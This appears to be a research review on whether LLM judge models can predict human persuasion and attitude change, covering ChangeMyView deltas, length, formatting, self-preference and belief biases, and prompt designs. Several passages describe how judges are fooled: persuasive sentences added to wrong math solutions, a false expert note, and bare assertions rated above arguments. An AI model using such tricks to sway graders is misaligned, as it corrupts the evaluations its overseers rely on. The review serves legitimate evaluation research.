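Some replies fail for reasons that aren't in the text. In discussions with at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two were about three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. A poster may have stopped reading by then or already changed their mind, and a model given only the post and one reply has no information about either. Chen and colleagues didn't test how well other people could predict the deltas, so it is unclear whether a human judge would have done better than 58.9%.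 In a pilot by Tan and colleagues, people did no better than chance at predicting which of two posters would change their mind.

The discussions may have been in the models' training data, because the collection has been public since 2016. Memorizing the outcomes would have raised the models' scores, so it can't explain why the scores were low. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, tested for memorization by giving GPT-5.4 mini 1,600 replies twice, once with the forum's name and once without. If the model had memorized the outcomes, naming the forum should have improved its accuracy, but it was right 53.6% of the time in both cases.

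Nobody assigned the replies at random. Comparing two replies to the same post rules out differences between posters, but not between the people who wrote the replies. Long replies may succeed because of their length, or because people who know more about a subject write more. For this reason, Tan and colleagues make no causal claims.

The results may not carry over to other readers or to text written by language models. Posters on ChangeMyView have volunteered to have their opinions challenged, and Chen and colleagues expect them to be younger and more politically engaged than most people. People wrote all the replies, which vary in ways that the output of recent models may not. If a judge does well partly by relying on the length of replies, it could do worse on AI-written arguments that are all about the same length.

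### Predicting deltas from model-generated ratings

Researchers can ask a model to rate particular qualities of a reply, rather than give a verdict, and then train a simple program to learn which qualities go with deltas. Most of this work uses a test set by Tan and colleagues, which pairs each of 807 successful replies with a similarly worded unsuccessful reply from the same discussion. Choosing the longer reply identifies the successful one about 60% of the time, so a useful judge has to do better than that.

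Labruna and colleagues asked five models to rate each reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 10, and counted the higher-rated reply as the model's choice. The models picked the successful reply in 54% to 57% of pairs when they saw only the replies, and in 59% to 62% when they also saw the post. As they had with Anthropic's arguments, the researchers also trained a small network on scores for six rhetorical strategies, such as oversimplifying or attacking someone's reputation. The network picked the successful reply in 61% to 65% of pairs. For most of the models, this was not significantly better than averaging the six scores.

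Arnaudo and colleagues used language models to identify the qualities to rate. GPT-5.4 mini made 6,000 comparisons among 300 replies and described differences that might affect persuasion. A larger model grouped these descriptions into 29 qualities, and GPT-5.4 mini rated new replies on each one. A regression trained on the ratings picked the successful reply in 62.6% of 800 pairs. GPT-5.4 mini was right in 56.9% of pairs when it chose between the replies directly, no better than choosing the longer reply (59.3%).

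The successful reply scored higher for concrete examples in 60% of pairs and for evidence in 58%. It scored higher for emotional appeals in 52% and for a confrontational tone in 49%, neither of which is distinguishable from chance. These percentages are not adjusted for length, though, and longer replies have more room for examples and evidence.

Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, found instead that conceding a point and showing empathy were the strongest signs of success, while replies that directly challenged the poster's argument were less likely to succeed. In the pairs that Arnaudo and colleagues used, the successful reply scored higher for concessions only 53% of the time. Freeborn and colleagues compared replies across different posts, so concessions may partly have reflected a discussion that was already friendly or a poster who was easy to persuade.

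Freeborn and colleagues also asked two Llama 3 models to forecast, partway through a discussion, whether the poster would award a delta. The researchers rescaled the forecasts using some of the real outcomes, but the forecasts were still slightly less accurate than assigning every discussion the average chance of success.

Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) report the highest accuracy, in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*. Three models rated each reply on eight qualities, including how interesting, truthful and worth sharing it was. The researchers also estimated from these ratings how much each reply would change a reader's belief, using an earlier experiment in which people had reported their beliefs before and after reading messages. A program trained on the ratings and the estimates then classified the replies.

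| Method | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Choosing the longer reply (Tan and colleagues; Arnaudo and colleagues) | 59–60% |
| Direct choice by GPT-5.4 mini (Arnaudo and colleagues) | 57% |
| Ratings from 1 to 10, with the post shown (Labruna and colleagues) | 59–62% |
| Network trained on six strategy scores (Labruna and colleagues) | 61–65% |
| Regression on the 29 discovered qualities (Arnaudo and colleagues) | 61–63% |
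| Direct choice by three models (Hoang and colleagues) | 57–65% |
| Program trained on eight ratings and estimated belief change (Hoang and colleagues) | 73–83% |

The 73–83% figure may be too high, because the models rated both replies to a post in the same prompt, and Hoang and colleagues don't say whether they shuffled the order. If the successful reply always came first, and the models tended to rate the first reply differently because of its position, the program could have learned to pick out the successful reply by its position instead of the quality of its argument.

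The order in which models see these replies can have a large effect on which one they pick. When Labruna and colleagues showed models both replies at once, the models picked the successful one 78% to 85% of the time if it came second, but 31% to 38% of the time if it came first. Rating each reply in a separate prompt would show how much of the higher accuracy remains without the order effect.

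## What judge models reward: length, fluency, formatting and agreement with their own views

On ChangeMyView, longer replies changed more minds, and models accepted them more often. A judge model is biased on a feature, such as length, when the feature affects its ratings more or less than it affects people's attitudes, so preferring longer texts is not a bias by itself.

By this test, the models on the forum slightly undervalued length. In the regressions by Chen and colleagues, the weight on length (the logarithm of its odds ratio) was 0.38 for posters and 0.31 for models. It was lower still when the models answered as outside observers. Length itself may not persuade people, but it helps predict what does, so a judge that underweights it loses useful information.

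Most controlled studies of judges compare them with people's preferences or ratings, not with attitude change.

### Padded answers and naturally long ones

Judge models' preference for long answers was a familiar problem by 2024, when Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto introduced length-controlled win rates. These estimate how often a chatbot would win comparisons if its answers were as long as its rival's. For persuasion, the same adjustment could make scores less accurate, because it assumes that length should not affect the score.

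In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested judge models' preference for length with 50 pairs, each made up of an answer and a padded version about 2.8 times as long. A judge's length score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Soumik calculated a formatting score the same way, from pairs that presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings, bold text and bullet points.

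In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) instead used 2,391 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers and correlated each judge's verdicts with the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including the five that Soumik tested.

| Judge | Length score, padded answers (Soumik) | Formatting score (Soumik) | Correlation with length, ordinary answers (Norman and colleagues) |
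|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.004 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro often chose padded answers, yet length barely predicted their verdicts on ordinary ones. Ordinary long answers differ from short ones in other ways, such as how much they ramble, and these differences may have offset the bias toward length. A correlation near zero also doesn't prove that a judge is unbiased, because if people preferred the longer answers, a judge that gave length no weight would undervalue it.

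The small negative scores for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, because the standard error with 50 pairs can be as large as 0.14. In 25 pairs where Soumik had cut one answer off early, all five judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, also collected people's choices. They used GPT-4o to rewrite answers with more of one feature (padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness), then to rewrite each result to remove that feature, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The three judge models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) disagreed with the human majority most often on padding and vagueness. This is better evidence of a length bias than Soumik's scores because it compares the judges with people rather than with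 an ideal judge that always declares a tie.

### Formatting and fluency

Soumik checked the formatting result against two people, who judged 30 of the pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the judge models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human figure. With only 30 pairs, chance could explain the gap between 57% and 73%, but not the gap between 57% and 97%.

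People do not always care so little about formatting. On the forum, the odds ratios for formatting were nearly the same for posters and models. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested four reward models, which developers train to score answers as people would, and these chose lists over prose about as often as people did. A preference for formatting may therefore be a bias only for some kinds of formatting and some readers.

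There is much less evidence on fluency than on length. The closest controlled test is *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026). It used emails by learners of Japanese, along with versions that native speakers had rewritten without changing the meaning. Each of 1,536 people read one email and rated its writer on a five-point scale, and six models rated the same emails.

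People rated the learners 1.11 points lower for fluency, 0.57 lower for qualities such as competence and intelligence, and 0.49 lower for qualities such as warmth and trustworthiness. All six models also rated them lower on all three measures, but usually by less. GPT-5.4's gap was smaller than people's for fluency (0.95) but slightly larger for competence (0.62). No model's gap for warmth and trustworthiness exceeded 0.38.

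Most of these models undervalued fluency relative to people's ratings. But the people were rating the writers of polite requests and refusals, which weren't attempts to change the raters' opinions. A controlled test of persuasion would compare a judge model's scores for fluent and clumsy versions of the same argument with the attitude change each version produced in people.

### How preference training rewards polish

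Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people have chosen the better one. The model learns to give each answer a score s, and these scores imply a probability that people would choose answer 1 over answer 2:

P(answer 1 chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training examples and found that when only one of the two answers was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time. This may be partly because careful answers tend to have both good content and a clear layout. But a reward model can fit these choices by adding ln(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64, to the score of any answer with a list, which is easier to learn than recognising good content.

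A reward model can then turn a modest human tendency into a fixed rule. If two answers are otherwise equal, the extra 0.64 always gives the structured one the higher score, although people chose structured answers only about two thirds of the time. Jargon had an even smaller advantage in the training data, at 54.4%, but a small bonus is enough to decide such a pair. The five features in the controlled pairs had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

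Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, which supports the idea that the training data caused part of the problem. But disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

Developers train chatbots with reward models, which are built from people's preferences between answers, and the same chatbots often serve as judges. The people who supplied those preferences were choosing the better answer to a question, not reporting whether it had changed their mind.

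### Judges and their own writing

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour text it generated. It is easy to overestimate, because a judge may also choose its own answer when that answer is better, or by guessing when the question is too hard for it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated guessing from favouritism. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and recorded how often the judge chose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one by another model and repeated the comparison. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference:

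self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

For example, on open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own answer over a better one 39.1% of the time, but only 6.8 percentage points of that remained after the subtraction. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate was 43.5%, and 22.9 points remained. Across the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, the judges' uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

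Judges may also favour models related to them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of judges' preferences for their own model family, cites work linking self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. If that link is causal, a judge would give higher scores to any text that resembles its own output. Human writers could then score lower than models for equally persuasive arguments.

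### Flattery, agreement and deference

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please others, can distort a judge model's scores even when the judge isn't talking to anyone, because the text it scores may contain flattery or a confident claim. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that judge models chose the flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. But the people were reading answers to somebody else's question, and might have liked the flattery more if it had been aimed at them.

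A model that simulates a listener may also change its answers too easily. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, found that models' answers on political topics shifted towards whichever argument the prompt contained, and that the argument's strength affected how often this happened. A good simulation of a listener should shift somewhat, so the shift is a bias only if it is larger or smaller than the shift in people who read the same arguments.

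Chen and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains why models accepted more replies when playing the poster than when observing. The difference was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which accepted most replies as the poster but, as an observer, accepted only about 24% of the successful replies and 17% of the unsuccessful ones. Its total error rate hardly changed, so sycophancy may explain why it accepted so many replies as the poster, but not why it was so poor at distinguishing successful replies from unsuccessful ones.

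Judges can also defer to claims of expertise. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect a database to check whether another AI system had moved the data correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but failed the work after reading a false note that appeared to come from an expert. The score was 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the note.

### A bare assertion above a well-made argument

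Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether judge models give higher persuasiveness ratings to claims that match what training has taught them to treat as true or acceptable. Their dataset, ConvinceQA, has 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, of which 473 are matters of opinion, 442 are misinformation and 348 are harmful. It includes arguments on opposing sides of the same claim, so researchers can change the position while keeping the form of the argument similar.

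The simplest test used single sentences with no supporting argument. One judge rated "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" 1 out of 7 for persuasiveness. Changing "can" to "cannot" raised the rating to 6, and the judge credited the new sentence with evidence it did not contain. Human raters gave both versions a 1.

All 15 models showed the same bias. With one of the prompts, the average rating gap between a harmful claim and its negation was 2.56 points for Aya Expanse 8B, 1.57 for GPT-4o mini and 0.78 for Qwen3 4B. The largest average gap for any model and type of claim was 3.4 points. Judges also gave scores of 6 or 7 to bare assertions they agreed with, but only 1 or 2 to well-made arguments for the opposite side. Zahraei and colleagues found this even when the prompt told the judge to rate only the rhetoric.

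The researchers examined the reasoning of eight models in cases they counted as failures, where a model rated a bare assertion at least 5. In 88% of these failures, the model acknowledged that the assertion had no evidence and rated it highly anyway. One model wrote, "Although it lacks supporting evidence or elaboration, its straightforwardness makes it persuasive." In another 11%, the model appealed vaguely to experts or scientific consensus, and in 1% it invented a specific source.

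### Where the belief effect comes from

The bias grew during training. Tulu 3, an open model, is available after each of its three training stages, which use example answers, then pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally tasks whose answers a program can check. The table gives the average gap between a claim and its negation for each stage, measured with the same prompt.

| Training up to and including | Harmful claims | Misinformation |
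|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| Preferred and rejected pairs | 2.44 | 3.29 |
| Tasks with checkable answers | 2.38 | 3.14 |

Zahraei and colleagues attribute the bias to the training data rather than the training method, because it was present at every stage. But the data and the method both changed between stages, so this doesn't establish which one caused the bias. The figures do show that the gap was already large before the model was trained on any preference pairs.

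A judge model might rate true claims more highly because truth usually makes an argument more persuasive. To rule this out, the researchers invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, so that no claim about him would be true or false. They trained one copy of OLMo 3 7B on 1,002 documents praising Anvik and another on 836 documents criticising him. Training on praise raised the model's rating of "Soriel Anvik is honest" from 1 to 6 and lowered its rating of a strong argument against him from 7 to 1. Training on criticism had the opposite effect.

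The average changes were much smaller than these examples, mostly between 1 and 2 points. Some of the original ratings were also odd. For example, before the critical training, the model gave 7 to the bare claim that Anvik was compassionate, although other bare claims about him had started at 1. The averages still show that training a model to believe something can change its persuasiveness ratings. The training was unusually intensive, with 40 passes through the praise and 500 through the criticism, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary models.

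The bias also appeared in other kinds of judging. Gemma 2 9B scored well-written essays 3.40 points lower when they reached a harmful conclusion, and GPT-4o mini scored them 2.76 points lower. The difference for Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.24. In a related result, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges relied on their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference answer they were supposed to grade against.

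### Persuasive wording in wrong solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether rhetoric can raise scores in a task where it should have no effect. They collected wrong solutions to problems from six mathematics datasets and added sentences using one of seven persuasion techniques, such as claims that a mathematics expert had validated the solution or that the grader had previously supported the same reasoning. Fourteen judge models scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

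All 14 judges were susceptible to some of the techniques. The largest increase was about 8%, when an appeal to consistency with past grading raised the average score GPT-3.5 Turbo gave on one set of problems from 3.88 to 4.19. In a detailed comparison of four judges, appeals to consistency raised scores by an average of 3.55%, counting only the cases where the score rose. Appeals to pity raised scores in 7 of 24 cases and lowered the scores Qwen 2.5 72B gave on all six problem sets.

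Larger models were not much more resistant to the added sentences, which also influenced judges that compared two solutions. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) reports a similar weakness in five open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. The models made confident errors on factual questions after reading persuasive arguments for false answers.

If adding a sentence that claims an expert's approval raises a judge model's score for a mathematical solution, the increase is an error, because the claim cannot correct a calculation. In a persuasive text, the same sentence might change people's minds, so a judge that raised its score by the right amount would be unbiased. To find out whether judge models overreact to rhetoric, researchers would have to show people the same wording and measure how much their attitudes change.

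### Which biases could weaken the correlation with attitude change

A bias can weaken a correlation only if it affects some texts more than others, so several of these biases are unlikely to explain the weak results in the earlier studies.

Length differed little in the single-message experiments, where arguments were about 200 or 250 words long. It varied widely on the forum, but the models gave it slightly too little weight, which would explain only a small part of their poor agreement with posters. Self-preference can't explain the forum results because people wrote all the replies. It could matter more in Anthropic's study, which included arguments by both people and Claude, and Anthropic suggested it as a possible cause.

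Agreement with the judge's beliefs is a stronger candidate. It is the only one of these biases that researchers have shown in persuasiveness ratings with the position deliberately varied, and Anthropic's experiment had claims on both sides of every topic. Suppose that half of the arguments match a judge's beliefs and that these receive 1.6 points more than the others, about the gap for GPT-4o mini on harmful claims. This adds a standard deviation of 0.8 points to the scores. If the rest of the score also has a standard deviation of 0.8, and agreement has nothing to do with attitude change, the correlation shrinks by a factor of

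0.8 / √(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.71

A correlation of 0.50 would fall to about 0.35. A gap of only 0.4 points would lower it to about 0.49. The gaps above come from harmful claims and misinformation, and the gap could well be small for Anthropic's less divisive topics.

The effect also depends on what the audience believes. Most readers already agree that bleach cannot cure COVID-19, so a bare statement of this will change few minds, and a rating of 6 is far too high a prediction of attitude change. But a low rating for a well-written argument that bleach is a cure may predict attitude change well, even though it underrates the rhetoric. On contested political questions, people who initially disagree can change their attitudes more. A judge that shared the audience's views would give its lowest ratings to the arguments that could change attitudes most, which could reduce the correlation further than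 the calculation above suggests.

Researchers could check for this in Anthropic's released data by calculating the correlation separately for arguments the judge agrees with and those it opposes. If both correlations were clearly higher than the overall one, the judge's beliefs would explain part of the weak result. On the forum, a model with the equivalent problem would accept or reject both replies to a post because of the position they defend. Since exactly one reply in each pair succeeded, such a model would be right half the time, not far below the 54% to 59% that the eight models achieved.

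## Whether a better prompt brings judges closer to people

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest way to try to improve a judge model, but an instruction alone may not be enough. In the ConvinceQA experiments, judges favoured claims they agreed with even when the prompt told them to rate only the rhetoric. Researchers have also tried changing whose viewpoint the judge takes, asking it to predict a reader's belief instead of rating a text, and telling it about the reader. Other options are a detailed rubric, worked examples and several judges.

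A new prompt can change many of a judge's verdicts without making them more accurate. A judge that rates too many arguments as persuasive may start rejecting more of them, including some that changed people's minds. Its ratings will match measured attitude change more closely only if it gets better at distinguishing arguments that change people's minds from those that don't.

### Playing the poster or observing

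Chen and colleagues tested models on the same ChangeMyView replies with two prompts. The first had the model play the poster, and the second had it act as an impartial observer and predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view. The rest of the wording, including the rule for what counts as a change, was almost the same.

The change of viewpoint affected Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite most. The errors below are percentages of all replies.

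| Gemini's viewpoint | Missed successes | False successes | Total error | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poster | 8.0% | 37.6% | 45.6% | 0.09 |
| An observer | 38.2% | 8.6% | 46.8% | 0.06 |

Gemini gave the same verdict from both viewpoints on only 41% of the replies. Nearly all the other verdicts switched from yes to no. About half of these switches corrected a mistake and half introduced one, so the total error hardly changed.

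All eight models accepted fewer replies as observers than as the poster, though some changed much less than Gemini. GLM-4.7, which already rejected most replies as the poster, gave the same verdict from both viewpoints 90% of the time. People tend to err the other way, expecting a persuasive message to influence others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect.

The observer prompt would look much better than the poster prompt on the forum itself, where few replies succeed. If 3 replies in 100 succeeded, Gemini would make about 73 errors per 100 replies when judging as the poster and 19 when judging as an observer. But most of this improvement would come from rejecting more replies, since rejecting every reply would produce only 3 errors.

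### Which text cues moved closer to the human pattern

Chen and colleagues also repeated their regression with the observers' verdicts. For most features on which the models had differed from the posters, the models' weights moved closer to the posters'. The largest correction was for the length of the original post. Models playing the poster were much less likely to accept replies to long posts, and this effect was considerably weaker when they were observers.

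The models' use of two cues moved further from the human pattern. They had already given reply length slightly too little weight, and as observers they gave it even less. They had also been more willing to accept replies to posts that often used "I" and "my", and this tendency grew stronger. Use of these words made no detectable difference to the posters' own decisions.

The sample fixed the posters' rate of persuasion at 50% for every post, so neither the correction for post length nor the growing effect of "I" and "my" shows whether the models became more like people. Features of the replies allow a fairer comparison. The models moved further from the posters on reply length, which was the strongest predictor of the posters' decisions.

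The observer prompt reduced acceptance by 24 to 26 percentage points for replies that appealed to reason, alone or with other appeals, and by 14 to 20 points for the rest. Without the observer prompt, models accepted 66% of the replies that combined reason, emotion and credibility, while posters accepted 57%. The published declines imply that the models accepted about 40% to 42% of these replies as observers, so they went from overestimating acceptance by 9 points to underestimating it by at least 15.

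The models' acceptance rate for the few replies that appealed only to emotion was already too low, and it fell further, from 24% to between 5% and 10%.

### Asking for a prediction instead of a rating

In the MIT-led study of advice from a chatbot, Shen and colleagues asked four models to predict each participant's belief after the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt contained the belief statement, the participant's starting belief and the full conversation. The models were told to give a few sentences of reasoning and then a number. The researchers subtracted the starting belief from this number and compared the predicted shift with the real one.

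| Model | Correlation with the real shift | Root mean square error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 19.98 | 14.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 | 21.92 | 16.55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 21.26 | 15.87 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.384 | 21.29 | 15.64 |

The errors are in points on the 100-point scale. The average absolute error counts every point of error equally, and the root mean square error gives extra weight to large errors.

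GPT-4o's persuasiveness ratings of the same conversations had a correlation of only 0.137 with the size of the belief change. The prediction question seems to work more than three times as well, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the predictions also had to get the direction of the change right, which a persuasiveness rating can't indicate.

The biggest difference is that the prediction prompt included the starting belief. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but can fall by 95. Careless answers have a similar effect. A person whose settled view is about 80 might set the slider to 92 the first time and 79 the second, an apparent fall of 13 points even if the conversation had no effect. High starting beliefs therefore tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, a pattern called regression to the mean.

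### How much the starting belief could predict alone

If beliefs are equally spread out before and after the conversations, the correlation between the starting belief and the shift is

r = −(standard deviation of shifts) / (2 × standard deviation of beliefs)

The shifts had a standard deviation of 22.4 points. If beliefs had a standard deviation of 28, r would be −0.40; with 25 it would be −0.45, and with 30 it would be −0.37. For comparison, answers spread evenly over the scale would have a standard deviation of 29. A rule that ignored the conversation and predicted a move towards the middle could therefore do about as well as the four models.

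Shen and colleagues did not report how well the starting belief alone predicted the shifts, so it is unclear how much the conversations improved the models' predictions. The conversations may still have helped. Suppose predictions from the starting belief alone correlated at 0.40 with the real shifts and at 0.70 with GPT-4o's predictions. After removing what the starting belief explained, GPT-4o's predictions would still correlate at about 0.28 with the shifts. The researchers released their data, so anyone could calculate the real figure.

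The models' errors are large compared with the shifts. Predicting the average shift for everyone would give a root mean square error of 22.4. GPT-4o's error was about 11% smaller, and Llama's only 2% smaller.

Gemini and Llama had average absolute errors of 15.9 and 16.6 points, slightly worse than a rule that predicted no change for anyone. That rule would be off by 15.7 points, the average size of a shift. The models' correlations could still be above 0.4 because a correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. A model that always predicted four times the real shift would have a perfect correlation, but it would be off by 30 points when the real shift was 10. Ideal rescaling would have lowered Llama's root mean square error from 21.9 to about 20.2, but a researcher would need measured belief changes to find the right scale.

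GPT-4o's predictions were 1.3 points too low on average, while Llama's were 2.8 points too high. Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o treats people's beliefs as more stable than they are. This doesn't follow from the average error, because a prediction that is too low overstates the change in someone whose belief fell.

The correlation also varied with the assistant's instructions. GPT-4o did best, at 0.54, when the assistant had a harmful goal and a profile of the participant. When the assistant had a profile and a prosocial goal, no model exceeded 0.34. The researchers suggest that overt persuasion has more predictable effects. The evidence for this is weak, because only Llama's prediction errors differed significantly in size between the six versions of the assistant.

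### Profiles of the reader

Shen and colleagues also repeated the prediction task with a profile of each participant, including age, occupation, income, personality, moral values and life goals. The correlation rose from 0.384 to 0.424 for DeepSeek, but changed by less than 0.01 for the other three models. The root mean square error fell by about half a point for Llama and DeepSeek and by less for Gemini, while GPT-4o's rose slightly.

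Profiles may have helped so little because the models already knew each participant's starting belief. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) tested how well models predict people's existing positions, not changes in them. On political questions, the models scored an average of 50.1 with no information about the person, about the same as guessing. That rose to 57.5 with demographic details, 56.8 with some of the person's other beliefs, and 58.5 with both. This information helps a model predict a person's position, but it may help little in predicting how easily that person would change it.

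Models may also fail to use a profile well. In a study by Rescala and colleagues, adding debate.org voters' views on other issues to their demographic details hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy at predicting their positions before a debate (42.7% without the views, 42.5% with them). A program trained on the same kinds of information was right at least 55% of the time, so the profiles contained useful information that GPT-4 did not use.

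### A simulated poster with a persona

The best evidence that information about the reader helps comes from *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models persuade simulated people. For the forum part of the test, the researchers wrote a persona for each poster, covering traits such as personality and speaking style, based on the poster's activity across topics and language patterns. They removed the poster's last message from each real discussion and had DeepSeek V3.2 write a replacement. The same model then scored how far the poster had been persuaded, from 1 to 9.

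Accuracy here is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful discussion gets a higher score than an unsuccessful one. It was 66.9% with the persona and 60.5% without it, compared with 50% for guessing. A persona based on someone's own posts may be more useful than a list of demographic details because it can reflect how that person argues.

The judge's AUC was 96% on the original discussions, but these included the poster's last message, which could reveal whether the poster had been persuaded. The judge did much worse when a model had to predict the poster's response.

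Han and colleagues also compared simulated people with real ones. Five people described themselves and had 50 conversations with a persuader model, which then had matching conversations with simulations based on those descriptions. The judge model's scores for how far each person was persuaded had a correlation of 0.45 with its scores for the matching simulation. Since both sets of scores came from the judge, the correlation does not show that the real and simulated people changed their minds by similar amounts.

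### A map of the reader's beliefs

A prompt can also describe how a reader's beliefs depend on one another. For example, someone who thinks short videos reduce attention spans has a reason to think social media makes people stupid. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of simulating a reader: a language model with an ordinary prompt, the same kind of model with a map of related beliefs in its prompt, and a separate program. The program stored a probability for each belief and updated these probabilities by fixed rules after every message. The rules relied on a language model to split the persuader's messages into claims and score each claim for its direction, rhetoric and relevance to particular beliefs. A language model also wrote the simulated reader's replies.

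| Measure | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with map | Separate program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness out of 100 (real people scored 80.0) | 64.7 | 64.2 | 81.3 |
| Error in reproducing people's beliefs (0 is perfect) | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.143 |
| Extra movement after bare assertions | +0.076 | +0.098 | −0.069 |
| Difference between arguing for and against a claim | 0.154 | 0.236 | 0.077 |

Adding the map to the prompt barely changed the first two measures and made the last two worse. The third measure compared the effect of GPT-5's arguments with the effect of simply repeating that a claim was true or false. Both prompted readers moved more after the repeated assertions. In one case, the assertions moved the reader's stated belief by 89 percentage points, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by 0.3.

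The separate program looks better on most measures, but the evidence that it behaves like real people is limited. GPT-5.4 gave the human-likeness scores, so they depend on another judge model. The belief errors came from a survey of 76 people about one claim. All three simulations had slightly smaller errors than predictions based on another person with similar starting beliefs (0.151). Moore and colleagues also did not test how people respond to the bare assertions, although these seem unlikely to persuade people more than GPT-5's arguments.

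The choice of simulation also affected how the persuaders ranked. The one that only repeated the bare assertion ranked second of six with the ordinary prompt, first with the map and last with the separate program. A developer who used either prompted reader to train a persuader could therefore reward it for repeating itself.

### Rubrics and worked examples

No published experiment appears to have changed only the rubric, or added worked examples, and then compared the judge's persuasiveness ratings with measured attitude change. The evidence on rubrics is mostly indirect.

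On the ChangeMyView pairs, the network that Labruna's team trained was slightly more accurate than a single persuasiveness rating. For most models, averaging separate scores for six rhetorical strategies worked about as well as the network. Scoring the strategies separately may therefore improve accuracy by a few percentage points.

Rubric writers also can't easily know beforehand which parts of a rubric should count most. When Hoang and colleagues trained a program on models' ratings of eight qualities, the most useful were willingness to share the message and epistemic emotion (feelings such as curiosity and surprise). A rubric writer might well have given more weight to logic or evidence. But the program learned its weights from real outcomes, so its accuracy does not show how well the same eight questions would work in a prompt alone.

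A judge model can follow the same instructions as people and still use the scale differently. Shen and colleagues adapted their human raters' instructions for a judge model in a small check on conversations with hidden goals. The model's ratings correlated with the raters' at 0.57, but it gave much lower scores than they did to the conversations in which the assistant had a hidden goal.

A shared rubric can also make judge models agree with each other, but that agreement doesn't show that they agree with people. Dementaviciute and colleagues had GPT-4o and a Claude model rate attempts to persuade a reluctant partner on the same five-point effectiveness rubric. The two models' ratings agreed fairly well (κ = 0.69, with larger disagreements counting more), but there were no human ratings to compare them with.

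There is even less evidence that worked examples help. The Google DeepMind judge had labelled examples in its prompt, but its task was to spot manipulative cues rather than predict attitude change, and the study did not report its performance without the examples.

Asking models to reason before answering has had mixed results. When Rescala and colleagues tried it, GPT-4's accuracy at predicting the positions voters held before a debate rose from 42.7% to 43.3%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 42.9% to 39.5%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance, and the task did not involve predicting changes of mind.

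Adding a specific correction to the prompt can help if a model makes a known error. Labruna's team added a sentence saying that a reader's support could also fall, which improved Gemma's predictions but hardly changed o3's.

### Several judges and both orders

Presenting a pair of texts in both orders cancels out a judge's preference for the first or second one. On the forum pairs, the models that Labruna's team tested strongly favoured the second reply. Averaged over both orders, their accuracy was about 55% to 61%. This average is a fairer measure of how well the models distinguish the replies, but using both orders gives them no new information about which reply persuaded the poster.

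Averaging several judges can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose k judges each have a correlation of v with attitude change and an average correlation of r̄ with one another. If their scores are equally spread out, the correlation between their average score and attitude change is

v × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r̄))

For eight judges with v = 0.12, this gives about 0.17 if r̄ = 0.4 and about 0.26 if r̄ = 0.1. On the forum, the models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so averaging their ratings would probably preserve many of their shared errors.

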